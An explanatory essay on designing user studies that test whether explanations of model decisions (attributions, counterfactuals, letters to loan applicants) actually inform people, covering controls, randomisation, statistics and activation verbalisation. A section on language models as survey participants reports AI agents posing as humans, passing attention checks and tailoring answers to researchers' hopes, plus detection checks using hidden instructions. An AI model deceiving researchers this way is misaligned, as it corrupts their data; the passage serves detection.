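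The baseline group saw a grid of 50 animals, sorted by how confidently the classifier labelled them. A second group saw counterfactual examples, in which an animal gradually changes until the classifier gives it the other label. A third group saw "concepts", sets of pictures with highlighted regions that an algorithm linked to the classifier's output.

Before comparing the three, Sixt and colleagues ran a study with 50 people who saw only the grid, to check that better explanations could improve on it. They could, because only 49% of participants gave the right answer about colour, compared with 86% for leg position. The main study had 240 participants, of whom the researchers kept 192:

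| Group | All attributes | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual examples | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Coin tosses would score 50%. The counterfactual examples have a gain of 0.69 over coin tosses but only 0.19 over the grid, and the difference in overall accuracy between the examples and the grid wasn't statistically significant. The concepts have a gain of −2.5 over the grid. People who saw them also scored well below 50%, so the concepts must have misled them.

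The overall score for counterfactual examples hides two opposite effects. The examples helped people notice that colour mattered, but they also led some people to think the background mattered too. The background changed slightly from picture to picture, though the classifier hardly relied on it, and 12 of the people who noticed the change thought it was relevant.

Plain examples also did well in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), an earlier study from Zimmermann's group. People learned more about part of a network from ordinary photographs than from computer-generated pictures. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, though, because the test also used photographs. Example applicants in a loan study could have a similar advantage if they closely resemble the applicant in question, so researchers should draw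 them at random.

**Random explanations.** Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random explanations as a "placebo" in a study with 796 participants. People saw bar charts of how much two models relied on various features of Airbnb listings to predict their prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. One group saw randomly generated importance scores. Their charts contained no information, so they should have been right half of the time. They were right 49.5% of the time in one version of the study, but 60.2% of the time in a version with more features.

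People had probably inferred their answers from something else on the screen. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. That choice would have been right in five of the ten comparisons in the first version and six of the ten in the second, which fits the scores closely, but they didn't test this directly. With SHAP's attributions, people were right 69.5% of the time in the second version, a gain of 0.39 over coin tosses but only 0.23 over the random charts. With charts from ridge regression, a simple type of model that many researchers consider easy to interpret, people scored 46.7%, well below the random charts.

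Random explanations can also raise scores by making people trust a model more. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a model that was right 87% of the time. When people saw the model's verdict and highlights on the words it weighted most, they agreed with it 78.7% of the time. With randomly highlighted words, they still agreed 73.4% of the time.

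Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed these data and found that real highlights raised people's accuracy by 0.10 and random ones by 0.07. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from people following a good model more often. This is less of a risk in a user-precision test, where the screen shows no prediction of the applicant's income for people to follow. But a random explanation may still lead them to answer when they should have chosen "cannot tell".

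The main drawback of random explanations is that they are usually false. The applicant with an income of 30 might get "income +4, debt −7", and a participant who reads this correctly will put her in the wrong band. The random group may then score lower than people who saw only the decision, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. In Colin and colleagues' study, people who saw highlights unrelated to the classifier did slightly worse than people who saw no highlights in all three rounds for huskies and wolves, but slightly better for leaves. A study with random explanations should therefore also have a decision-only group.

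Researchers can make false explanations more realistic by giving each applicant one that belongs to somebody else. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models instead of people to read written explanations of energy forecasts. The readers' accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one for a different case. Their confidence rose whichever explanation they got.

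An empty explanation such as "the application did not meet our criteria" contains nothing false about the applicant's income, so it avoids this problem. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) gave people chess puzzles with useful or empty explanations from an AI assistant. People who got useful explanations scored higher but weren't significantly more satisfied, so a study that asked only about satisfaction would have missed the difference.

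Empty explanations can affect people's behaviour. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people agreed with an AI classifier more often when they were given an empty explanation than when they were given none. In another, empty explanations increased trust when people believed they came from a human, but not from a machine. If an empty explanation raises coverage in a user-precision test, some of the extra answers given with a real explanation probably reflect misplaced confidence too.

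### The score of an ideal reader

The gain formula treats a perfect score as the maximum, but many explanations don't contain enough information for one. Guo and colleagues calculate the highest score that anyone could expect, using decision theory. They imagine an ideal reader who knows how often every combination of facts and explanations occurs and always gives the answer with the best expected score. In a user-precision test with one point for each correct answer, this means choosing the most probable band:

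ideal score = Σ *p*(*v*) × max *p*(*s* | *v*)

Here *v* is the decision and explanation that the participant sees, and *s* is the income band. For each *v*, the reader picks the band with the highest probability, and the sum averages the results over all possible *v*.

Suppose the lender's letters give only the main reason for a refusal, which is either income or debt. Of every 100 refused applicants:

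| Letter | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Main reason: income" | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| "Main reason: debt" | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The ideal reader answers "low" for the first letter and is right 50 times, and answers "middle" for the second and is right 20 times, for an ideal score of 0.70. Without the letters, the best strategy is to answer "low" every time, which scores 0.60, so the letters can add at most 0.10.

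If participants score 0.66, their gain over control is only 0.15, which suggests that they understood little. But they have captured 60% of what the letters could tell them:

(0.66 − 0.60) ÷ (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.60

Teaching people to read the letters better would add at most 0.04 to their scores, so the lender needs to put more information in the letters. With the attribution "income −2, debt −1, age 0" and the model's weights and averages, the ideal score would be 1, and participants who scored 0.84 could gain up to 0.16 by reading better.

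Unlike the perfect reader described earlier, the ideal reader never chooses "cannot tell". Researchers should therefore compare the ideal reader's score with the scores of participants who must also give a best guess.

Guo and colleagues mainly consider situations in which people can see the case, such as a doctor who has both an X-ray and an explanation of what a model made of it. They prove that an explanation can't raise the ideal score then, because the explanation depends only on the input and the output, and an ideal reader who has those can already extract everything relevant from them. The limit is therefore the same for every type of explanation. In a user-precision test, people can't see the input, so the limit depends on how much each explanation reveals, and researchers have to calculate it separately for each one.

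The calculation needs data on many applicants, and detailed explanations can easily distort it. If the lender gives attributions to two decimal places, almost every applicant in its files will have a unique set of numbers. Someone who had memorised the files could use those numbers to look up every income, so the ideal score would appear to be 1 even if the numbers were meaningless. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar explanations, estimating the probabilities from some of the cases and checking them on others. An algorithm's accuracy on new cases also sets a minimum for the ideal score, since the ideal reader would do at least as well. Researchers could train a network for this, like the one Luo and colleagues used to recover people's data from Shapley values.

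The ideal score can also reveal mistakes in a study. People can beat it only by luck or by having information that the calculation leaves out. If participants scored 0.84 with the lender's two letters, they probably found the answers elsewhere on the screen.

A control group can also do worse than the best possible guess. People who don't know that 60% of refused applicants have low incomes might score only 0.45. An explanation that raises their score to 0.60 may have taught them only that refused applicants tend to have low incomes. Guo and colleagues regard such improvements as a sign of poor task design, because telling people the percentages could have had the same effect.

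Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that participants should always know these percentages and how the researchers will score their answers. The gain over control would then show what the explanation conveys about the individual applicant. But real applicants don't get such percentages, so a study of how much a letter helps them should probably also include a group without this information.

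### Tasks with too little room

If people do almost as well without explanations as an ideal reader would do with them, a study can't show which explanation is best. Guo and colleagues give the example of an earlier study in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, and four types of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this result before the study began.

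Suppose the control group scores 0.90 and the ideal score is 0.94 for each of two explanations. People extract all the available information from one explanation and half from the other, so they score 0.94 and 0.92. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the study would need about 2,500 independent answers for each explanation. If the control group scored 0.34 instead, the two scores would be 0.94 and 0.64, and about 25 independent answers for each explanation would be enough.

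The gain over control is also unstable when baseline accuracy is close to 100%, because the formula then divides by a small number. In Sixt and colleagues' study, counterfactual examples raised accuracy on colour by 23.1 percentage points, a gain of 0.57. They lowered accuracy on the background by only 16.8 points, but this gives a gain of −4.0 because the baseline group had scored 95.8%. Only three of the 71 people in that group got the background wrong, and if they had got it right, the formula would have divided by zero.

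Researchers can find out how much room there is for an explanation to improve scores by testing the control group first, as Sixt and colleagues did. If the control group scores close to the ideal, they can use narrower income bands or choose applicants more evenly across the existing ones, then test a new control group before showing anyone an explanation.

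## Randomising cases, questions and people

An explanation can seem to help because keener people happened to read it, or because the right answers followed a pattern that participants noticed. Researchers can prevent this by leaving to chance anything that might otherwise line up with the explanation or the answer. In a user-precision test, that means six things:

| What to randomise | What can go wrong | False result |
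|---|---|---|
| The explanation a person sees | The first 100 people to sign up get A and the next 100 get B | A looks better because careful people signed up early |
| The cases | Researchers pick applicants with tidy explanations | The explanation looks clearer than it is for most applicants |
| The feature in the question | Every question is about income | People seem to understand attributions although they misread the minus sign |
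| The feature's true value | Every applicant has a low income | Anyone who always answers "below 40" gets full marks |
| The order of the questions | Debt questions always come last | Debt looks harder to infer because people are tired |
| The position of the right answer | The right answer is always at the top | People who click the first option look well informed |

Asking only about income would hide the misreading because people who misread the sign go wrong only on debt.

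Tests of explanations often use the cases that suit the explanation best. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues criticise crowdsourced studies of text descriptions for parts of image-recognition networks. These studies typically check a description only against the pictures that activate the part most strongly, which makes the results unreliable. A loan study would make the same mistake if it used only applicants whose incomes are easy to infer from attributions like "income −7".

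Cases don't all need the same chance of selection. Oikarinen and colleagues favour the most informative pictures and reach the same accuracy with about a thirteenth as many. This method, importance sampling, is fair if researchers know how likely they were to pick each case and give less weight to those they favoured.

Lim and colleagues asked everyone in their fill-in-the-blank experiments the questions in the same order, so the order can't by itself explain why people given "why" explanations did better. But it makes comparisons between questions unreliable. If the questions about outputs came last, people could do well on them because of practice, and a reader might wrongly conclude that outputs are easier to infer than inputs. With a new random order for each participant, practice and fatigue affect all questions equally on average.

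Answer options such as income bands would be confusing in random order, so researchers can instead list them from low to high for half the participants and from high to low for the rest.

### Choosing the applicants' feature values

Real features are related, so people can infer one from another. Imagine that the lender's files contain 1,000 refused applicants:

| | Debt below 20 | Debt 20 or more |
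|---|---|---|
| Income below 40 | 400 | 100 |
| Income 40 or more | 50 | 450 |

If researchers draw applicants at random, a participant who understands only the income score can assume that low earners have small debts and high earners have large ones. This is right for 850 of the 1,000 applicants, so the participant would get 85% of the debt questions right without understanding the debt score.

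One remedy is to invent applicants by drawing each feature independently. But this creates cases that rarely occur, such as an 18-year-old with an income of 12 and a debt of 300. The loan formula gives a sensible score to any combination, whereas a more complicated model fitted to past data may behave oddly on applicants unlike any in those data. Participants might then misread an accurate explanation because the model's behaviour makes no sense, and their errors would count against the explanation.

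Independent draws also don't fully solve the original problem, because the decision links the features again. Suppose incomes are 30 or 60 and debts are 10 or 40, with all four combinations equally common. The model approves only applicants with an income of 60 and a debt of 10. A participant who sees "refused" and works out that the income is 60 then knows that the debt is 40. To prevent this, researchers would have to use only values for which every combination leads to the same decision.

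Researchers can also use matched pairs, which they make by copying a real applicant and changing one feature. The refused applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15 could be paired with a copy whose debt is 5. The model also refuses the copy, with the attribution "income −2, debt +1, age 0". Some participants see the original and others see the copy. Only the debt and its score differ, so if the two groups' answers about debt differ by more than chance would produce, the debt score must be the reason. Someone who guesses the debt from the income would give the same answer for both applicants and be right about at most one.

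No participant should see both members of a pair, because comparing them would reveal which feature changed. The change should also be small enough to keep the copy realistic, and it shouldn't reverse the decision, because a changed decision would give people another clue.

Stratified sampling uses only real applicants. Researchers divide them into groups, such as the four in the table, and draw the same number from each. Guessing the debt from the income then succeeds only half the time. Researchers can weight the results to match the lender's usual mix of applicants, as with the equal income bands described earlier. If people score 90% and 60% in the top row of the table and 50% and 80% in the bottom row, the plain average is 70%. The average weighted by the number of applicants in each group is 80.5%.

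| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Removes all links between features before the model decides | Creates unrealistic applicants, and the decision can restore the links |
| Matched pairs | Shows whether people respond to one particular score | Half the applicants are invented, and each pair tests only one feature |
| Stratified sampling | Every applicant is real | Can't fill groups that have no applicants, and some links remain within groups |

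Stratified sampling is probably best for a study of real loan decisions, with a few matched pairs added if researchers want to know why people fail. Independent draws suit artificial tasks, such as rules about invented aliens, where no combination of features is strange.

### One explanation per person or several

Each participant sees one type of explanation in a between-subject design and every type in a within-subject design. Within-subject designs need fewer people because differences in ability largely cancel out. Someone who is good with numbers, for example, has that advantage with every explanation.

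In *FIPER*, Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues (2024) used a within-subject design to compare three ways of displaying a rule behind a credit-risk decision. Fifteen data science students answered three questions about each of three cases with each display, giving 405 answers. The students received instructions and a practice trial, and took five-minute breaks between displays.

Cappuccio and colleagues varied the order of the displays and questions with a Latin square, which puts each condition in each position equally often. For three explanations, the orders could be ABC, BCA and CAB. A third of participants get each order, so no explanation benefits from always coming last.

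This doesn't balance which explanation comes directly before which. In these three orders, A comes just before B twice, but B never comes just before A. If reading A helps people understand B, B gets an unfair advantage. Using all six possible orders of three explanations solves this. With four explanations, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough, because each explanation directly follows every other one exactly once.

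Even a perfectly balanced order doesn't remove carry-over, the effect of one condition on the next. The students in the *FIPER* study apparently saw the same three cases with every display, so they could remember earlier answers. The Latin square spreads this advantage evenly across the displays, but it probably also makes them look more alike than they are.

Carry-over can also favour one type of explanation. Suppose people score 80% with a rule, whether or not they have already seen an attribution. With an attribution, they score 60% if it comes first, but 75% if they have just learned from a rule how the model treats debt. If half the participants see each order, attributions average 67.5%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.5. Refused applicants usually get a single letter, so the 60% is the relevant figure. Researchers can estimate it by analysing only the first explanation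 each person saw, but then they lose the benefit of the within-subject design.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, point out that cases, unlike people, have no carry-over problem. An applicant's file doesn't change because someone has read an explanation of it. A good default is therefore to show each person one type of explanation but use every applicant with every type, so that no type is tested on easier applicants than another.

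### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 independent ones

If 50 people answer 20 questions each, the study has 1,000 answers. But someone who misreads the minus sign will probably do so repeatedly, so ten wrong answers from one person are weaker evidence than one wrong answer from each of ten people. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (questions per person − 1) × within-person correlation

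The within-person correlation is 0 if two answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person gets everything right or everything wrong. With a correlation of 0.1:

1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The 1,000 answers therefore contain about as much information as 345 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 2.9). If people get 70% right, the margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for 1,000 independent answers.

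Asking each person more questions helps less than recruiting more people. Doubling the questions to 40 per person raises the equivalent number of independent answers from 345 to 408, while doubling the people to 100 raises it to 690. The original 50 people can't provide more than the equivalent of 500 independent answers, however many questions they answer. This calculation applies to average scores and to comparisons between groups of people. Within-subject comparisons lose less precision because each person's general ability cancels out.

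### The applicants are a sample too

The design effect accounts for differences between people but not between applicants. If all 50 people judge the same 20 applicants, those 20 may happen to suit one explanation. Repeating the study with 20 new applicants could then give the opposite result.

Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticised this mistake in psychological research on language, where researchers test people on a sample of words and draw conclusions about words in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, analyses that treated only the people or only the words as a sample gave at least ten times the intended rate of false positives, which means at least 50% for a test meant to have a 5% rate. Nearly 40 years after Clark, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*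 (2012) found that researchers still seldom accounted for the sampling of their materials.

The formulas in Judd and colleagues' review show how much the number of applicants matters. Suppose two groups see different explanations of the same applicants. The uncertainty in the difference between their scores has three parts:

(standard error)² = 2 × person variance ÷ people per group + gap variance ÷ applicants + 2 × noise ÷ answers per group

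Person variance measures how much people differ in ability. Gap variance measures how much the difference between the two explanations varies from one applicant to another. Noise is everything else. The table uses plausible values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.17, and everyone answers one question about each of 20 applicants:

| People per group | Applicants in the study | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5.6 percentage points |
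| 500 | 20 | 4.6 percentage points |
| 50 | 80 | 4.0 percentage points |

Using four times as many applicants helps more here than using ten times as many participants. It also gives participants no extra work, because the researchers divide the 80 applicants into four sets and give each participant one set. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design when participants can't respond to many cases. They also cite a review of one research area where studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 cases.

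A mixed model handles both samples in one analysis. For right and wrong answers, it can take this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of the explanation + person + applicant + applicant's own response to the explanation

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The last three terms are random effects. Instead of treating these particular people and applicants as the only ones of interest, the model estimates how much people and applicants vary in general. It reports a clear effect only if the difference between explanations is large compared with that variation. In the statistics program R, the command would be:

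`glmer(correct ~ explanation + (1 | person) + (explanation | applicant), family = binomial)`

The last term in the log-odds equation is easy to leave out, but without it the model can't account for an explanation that works well for some applicants and badly for others. Judd and colleagues also warn against modelling each person's cases as unique to that person when everyone saw the same ones, which amounts to ignoring the variation between cases.

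People choose which of their randomly assigned questions to answer, so even a good mixed model cannot make user precision a fully randomised comparison. If readers of one explanation skip the hard questions and readers of another attempt them, the precision scores are calculated from different sets of questions. Researchers should therefore base their main test on all questions, asking everyone who chose "cannot tell" for a best guess, and report precision and coverage alongside it.

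### Fixing the rules in advance

Researchers can analyse the same answers in many ways. Two scores, two rules for excluding people and three sets of income bands make 12 possible analyses. If explanations had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

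Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the researchers put a dated plan in a public registry. It should state the main comparison, the number of people and applicants, the scoring rule, the statistical model and the reasons for excluding anyone. The researchers can still run other analyses, but readers will know which ones were added later.

Exclusions can undo the random assignment. Suppose 100 people start with each of two explanations. All 100 finish with explanation A and score 70% on average. Explanation B is so confusing that 30 people give up, and the remaining 70 average 80%. B looks better, but if the 30 would have averaged 40%, B's average across all 100 would have been 68%. Researchers should carry out checks before participants see any explanation, so that the explanation can't affect who fails them. They should also report how many people left each group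 and count unanswered questions as wrong in a second analysis.

### Language models as participants

Many studies recruit participants through online panels, which pay people small amounts to answer surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) described a program that can complete whole surveys in a person's place. It used OpenAI's o4-mini model, which later models have far surpassed. The program answered as an invented person, kept track of its earlier answers, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

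Two of Westwood's findings are especially worrying for user-precision tests. The program could read a short scenario and answer comprehension questions about it, which is much like inferring an income from an explanation. It could also guess what the researchers hoped to find and give answers that supported it.

Random assignment spreads such programs evenly across the groups, but they can still distort the results. Suppose people score 50% without an explanation and 70% with one, a gain over control of 0.40. If a fifth of the participants are programs that score 60% without an explanation and 98% with one, the overall scores become 52% and 75.6%, and the gain rises to 0.49. The study would then partly measure whether the information is in the explanation, rather than whether people can extract it. If the programs read "debt −1" correctly, their answers would also hide how many people misread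 it.

How common this is depends on the panel. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 checks on AI programs, on seven online panels and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five of the checks caught many AI programs and hardly any people:

- Typing patterns: unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, or suspicious pasting.
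- Questions that are too hard for people: a program gives itself away by answering them.
- Hidden instructions, in two versions: transparent text, which people can't see, tells the program to pick an unlikely option or write something unusual.
- reCAPTCHA v3: a Google tool that looks for signs of automated behaviour in the browser.

The five did not include ordinary attention checks, questions asking whether the respondent was using AI, or tasks involving sounds or pictures. Some of the 12 checks failed because AI programs passed them, and others because too many people got them wrong.

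At least one of the five checks flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on the Prolific panel and 41% of those on CloudResearch's standard service, which draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the flagged respondents may be people who looked up answers or pasted text. The checks detected all the autonomous commercial AI agents, including those given an expanded version of Westwood's instructions. They also detected six programs that outside experts had built to avoid detection without seeing the survey. A seventh program, whose designer knew the checks and could practise on them, passed every time. But it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, and took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes for people.

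Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood exaggerated the danger, because completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that checks accounts and looks for unusual patterns over time. PNAS rejected their reply. One of the researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study that Prolific paid for flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool. The figures differ, but both this study and Zhang and colleagues' suggest that the choice of panel matters a great deal.

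Open survey links are even riskier. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey, advertised partly on social media, for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks, then the number jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

People who ask a chatbot for help are harder to detect than programs that work alone. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants copied or pasted on one page of a pilot study on Prolific, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. In a user-precision test, people may be most tempted to seek help with the most confusing explanations, which would make those explanations look clearer than they are.

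Rilla and colleagues report that asking people not to use language models and blocking copy and paste somewhat reduces their use. Showing the explanation as a picture helps less, because many models can read screenshots. They consider supervised sessions, such as video calls, the most reliable option, but these take much more staff time. A small supervised group could still be worthwhile, since a large difference between its scores and the online group's would be a warning that online participants may be using language models.

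Most user-precision questions are multiple choice, so a study that relies on typing patterns needs at least one question with a typed answer. Hidden instructions also need care because screen-reading software may read them aloud to blind participants. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their checks, since the one program they failed to detect got through by using advance information about the checks.

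### A complete scheme for the loan study

This scheme compares three conditions: the decision alone, a feature attribution and a counterfactual example. It uses 300 people and 80 refused applicants.

1. Preregister the plan. The main outcome is the share of income and debt questions that people get right, including best guesses. The plan also fixes the exclusion rules and the mixed model.
2. Divide the refused applicants into the four groups used earlier, with incomes below 40 or at least 40 and debts below 20 or at least 20. Leave out anyone within 1 of a dividing line, then draw 20 applicants at random from each group.
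3. Split the 80 applicants at random into four sets of 20, each with five applicants from every group.
4. Write the questions before generating any explanations. Each participant answers one question per applicant, so an earlier question can't give away the answer to a later one. In each set, eight questions are about income, eight about debt and four about age. Five versions of each set rotate the features, so that every applicant gets questions about all three, though from different participants.
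5. Recruit people through a panel that verifies identities. Carry out the AI checks before showing any explanation, and recruit replacements for people who fail.
6. Let a computer assign each person to a condition, a set and a version. There are 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations. The computer shuffles all 60, assigns one to each of the next 60 people, and repeats this five times. Each condition ends up with 100 people, and early and late arrivals are spread evenly.
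7. Shuffle the 20 applicants separately for each person. Show the income and debt bands from low to high for a random half of each condition and from high to low for the rest, with "cannot tell" always last. Anyone who chooses it then gives a best guess.
8. Give no feedback, and keep the explanation on the screen until the person has answered.
9. Apply the exclusion rules without looking at scores or conditions, then run the mixed model. Report precision and coverage for each condition, the answers about age, and scores weighted to match the lender's usual applicants.

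Half the applicants in every set have low incomes and half have small debts, so always choosing the same band scores about 50%. An applicant's income band doesn't reveal the debt band. With the variances assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference between any two conditions would be about 3.3 percentage points, which would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about nine points. A pilot with a few dozen people and applicants would show whether those variances are realistic.

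## Explanations that repeat the input without explaining the model

Suppose a well-run study finds that an explanation raises user precision far above the control group's. It is tempting to conclude that the explanation is good. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People who read the explanation usually get the values of the relevant features right.
2. Similar people who don't read it get fewer of them right.
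3. So the explanation conveys those values.
4. An explanation that conveys the values of the relevant features tells people why the model gave its output.
5. So the explanation tells people why the model gave its output.

The study's measurements support the first two claims, and random assignment justifies the third. But no amount of data from the test supports the fourth, because that claim confuses accuracy about the input with faithfulness. An explanation is accurate about the input if its statements about the case are true, and faithful if it reports what determined the output. It can have either property without the other.

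### Three letters about the same refusal

The refused applicant earns 30, owes 15 and is 23 years old. Her income lowered her score by two points, her debt lowered it by one, and her age had no effect. The lender could send her any of these letters:

- The copy: "Income 30, debt 15, age 23. Decision: refused."
- The false reason: "We refused the loan because you are 23."
- The ranking: "Your income counted for more than your debt in this decision."

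If a lender explains a loan refusal by copying out the applicant's data, people who read the copy can answer every question about her income and debt, so user precision and coverage are both 1. They still don't know why the model refused the loan. A different model that refuses everyone under 25 would also have refused this applicant, and the copy would have been identical. More generally, if an explanation depends only on the input *x* and the output *f*(*x*), any two models that agree on *x* get the same explanation, so people's answers can't depend on which of those models made the decision.

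The applicant is 23, so the false reason is accurate about her, but it isn't faithful to the model. She may decide to apply again when she is older, which by itself wouldn't help. As shown earlier, this letter gets a perfect score if the researchers wrongly list age as the only relevant feature. Even with the correct list, people who read the letter can beat the control group, because age is a clue to income. Suppose half of all refused applicants are under 35, and 80% of these have low incomes, compared with 40% of the older half. People who see only "refused" do best by always answering "low", which is right 60% of the time. People who also learn the applicant's age can answer "low" for the younger half and "not low" for the older half, which is right 70% of the time. The gain over control is 0.25, even though the model ignores age.

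The ranking is faithful in what it covers, but it contains no values, so its readers would probably do about as well as the control group.

| Letter | True of the applicant? | True of the model? | User precision for income and debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Yes | Makes no claim | 1 |
| False reason | Yes | No | Can be above the control group's |
| Ranking | Gives no values | Yes | About the same as the control group's |

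The only letter that tells her something true about the model may well come last.

### Changing the test to catch them

Scoring only the features that are actually relevant prevents an explanation that gives a false reason from getting full marks, but an explanation that copies the whole input can still get them because it includes every relevant feature.

A length limit works better against copying because the lender must choose which features to mention. Suppose a file contains 20 features, two of them relevant, and the letter has room for two. A lender who picks two at random will convey 10% of the relevant values on average, while one who picks the right two will convey them all. With only three features in the file, random picks would convey 67%, so the limit hardly matters unless most features are irrelevant. A lender could also mention income and debt in every letter because customers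 expect it, without checking what the model used. These letters would score well while the model relied on those features, but fail when it relied on something unexpected, which is when applicants most need an explanation.

Researchers can also ask which features mattered, as Sixt and colleagues did with their invented animals. Readers of the copy would have to guess, readers of the false reason would answer "age", and readers of the ranking would answer correctly. Most people would guess income and debt anyway, so this question needs a control group too. Someone who correctly answers that debt mattered could still think that a larger debt would have helped.

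The remaining option is to compare readers of the explanation with people who have the application itself. This is pointless for questions about the applicant's income, which anyone with the application can look up, but useful for questions about the model, such as whether it would have granted the loan to a 50-year-old with the same finances. An explanation that only copies the application gives its readers no advantage over people who have the application. If a real explanation gives no advantage either, its readers probably learned nothing from it about the model that they couldn't have worked out from the application.

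### Readers who have only the text

Researchers have made this comparison for language models. A language model turns each piece of a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them layer by layer. Activation verbalisation methods use another language model, the verbaliser, to describe those numbers in words, so that researchers can learn what the original model, the target, is doing with the text. They usually have the text already, so a description that only repeats it isn't much use.

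Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single word or word fragment into the verbaliser while it processes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions from the activations for a whole text. Li and colleagues compared both methods with the same language model given the text and the question but no activations.

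The six tasks came from earlier research on these methods. They asked for a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product, and the constellation a star belongs to. These were the average accuracies:

| What the reader had | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, with LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
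| Activations, with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the plain text. This holds on average, but with Llama, LIT did significantly better on an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and position (0.66 against 0.59), and significantly worse on the origin of dishes (0.45 against 0.58). Patchscopes did badly even though it produced many answers to each question and needed only one to be right.

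A further experiment shows that LIT could have been just recovering the text, though equal scores don't prove that it was. Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text alone. Llama's accuracy averaged 0.64 across the six tasks, the same as LIT's.

A verbaliser can also answer from its own general knowledge. To detect this, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of 72 invented people, which the verbaliser had never seen. In one version the details fitted the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In another they shuffled the details, so he came from France and liked skiing. In a third they made everything up, so Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played Zephyrball. With Llama, LIT named the right country for 72% of people in the first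 version, 3% in the shuffled one and none in the made-up one, so it had apparently been guessing countries from names.

The zero could have another cause, since the activations came from the sentence "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the target may not have retrieved the person's country at that point. The reverse experiment avoids this problem because the verbaliser had learned about the made-up people and the target hadn't, so a faithful description would have contained none of the made-up facts. LIT still gave the "right" answer for 12% to 45% of people, depending on the question, and those facts can only have come from the verbaliser.

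These experiments used fairly small models, and they don't show that verbalisation never works. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three versions of one model that had each learned to conceal a different secret word. Given the same text, the verbaliser gave a different answer for each version, which it couldn't have done by copying the text. The equivalent test in the loan example would be to swap the lender's model for the one that refuses everyone under 25 and see whether the letter changes.

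### Descriptions that only need to identify a state

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a more recent kind of activation verbalisation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair a verbaliser with a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the result is close to the original, which they measure like this:

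fraction of variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. They acknowledge that this objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. To keep the descriptions readable, they first trained the verbaliser on summaries of the text before each activation, written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. It therefore starts out as something close to a summariser of the input.

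Descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens (words or word fragments), so they can't copy longer training texts in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the text, and they think more training could make this worse.

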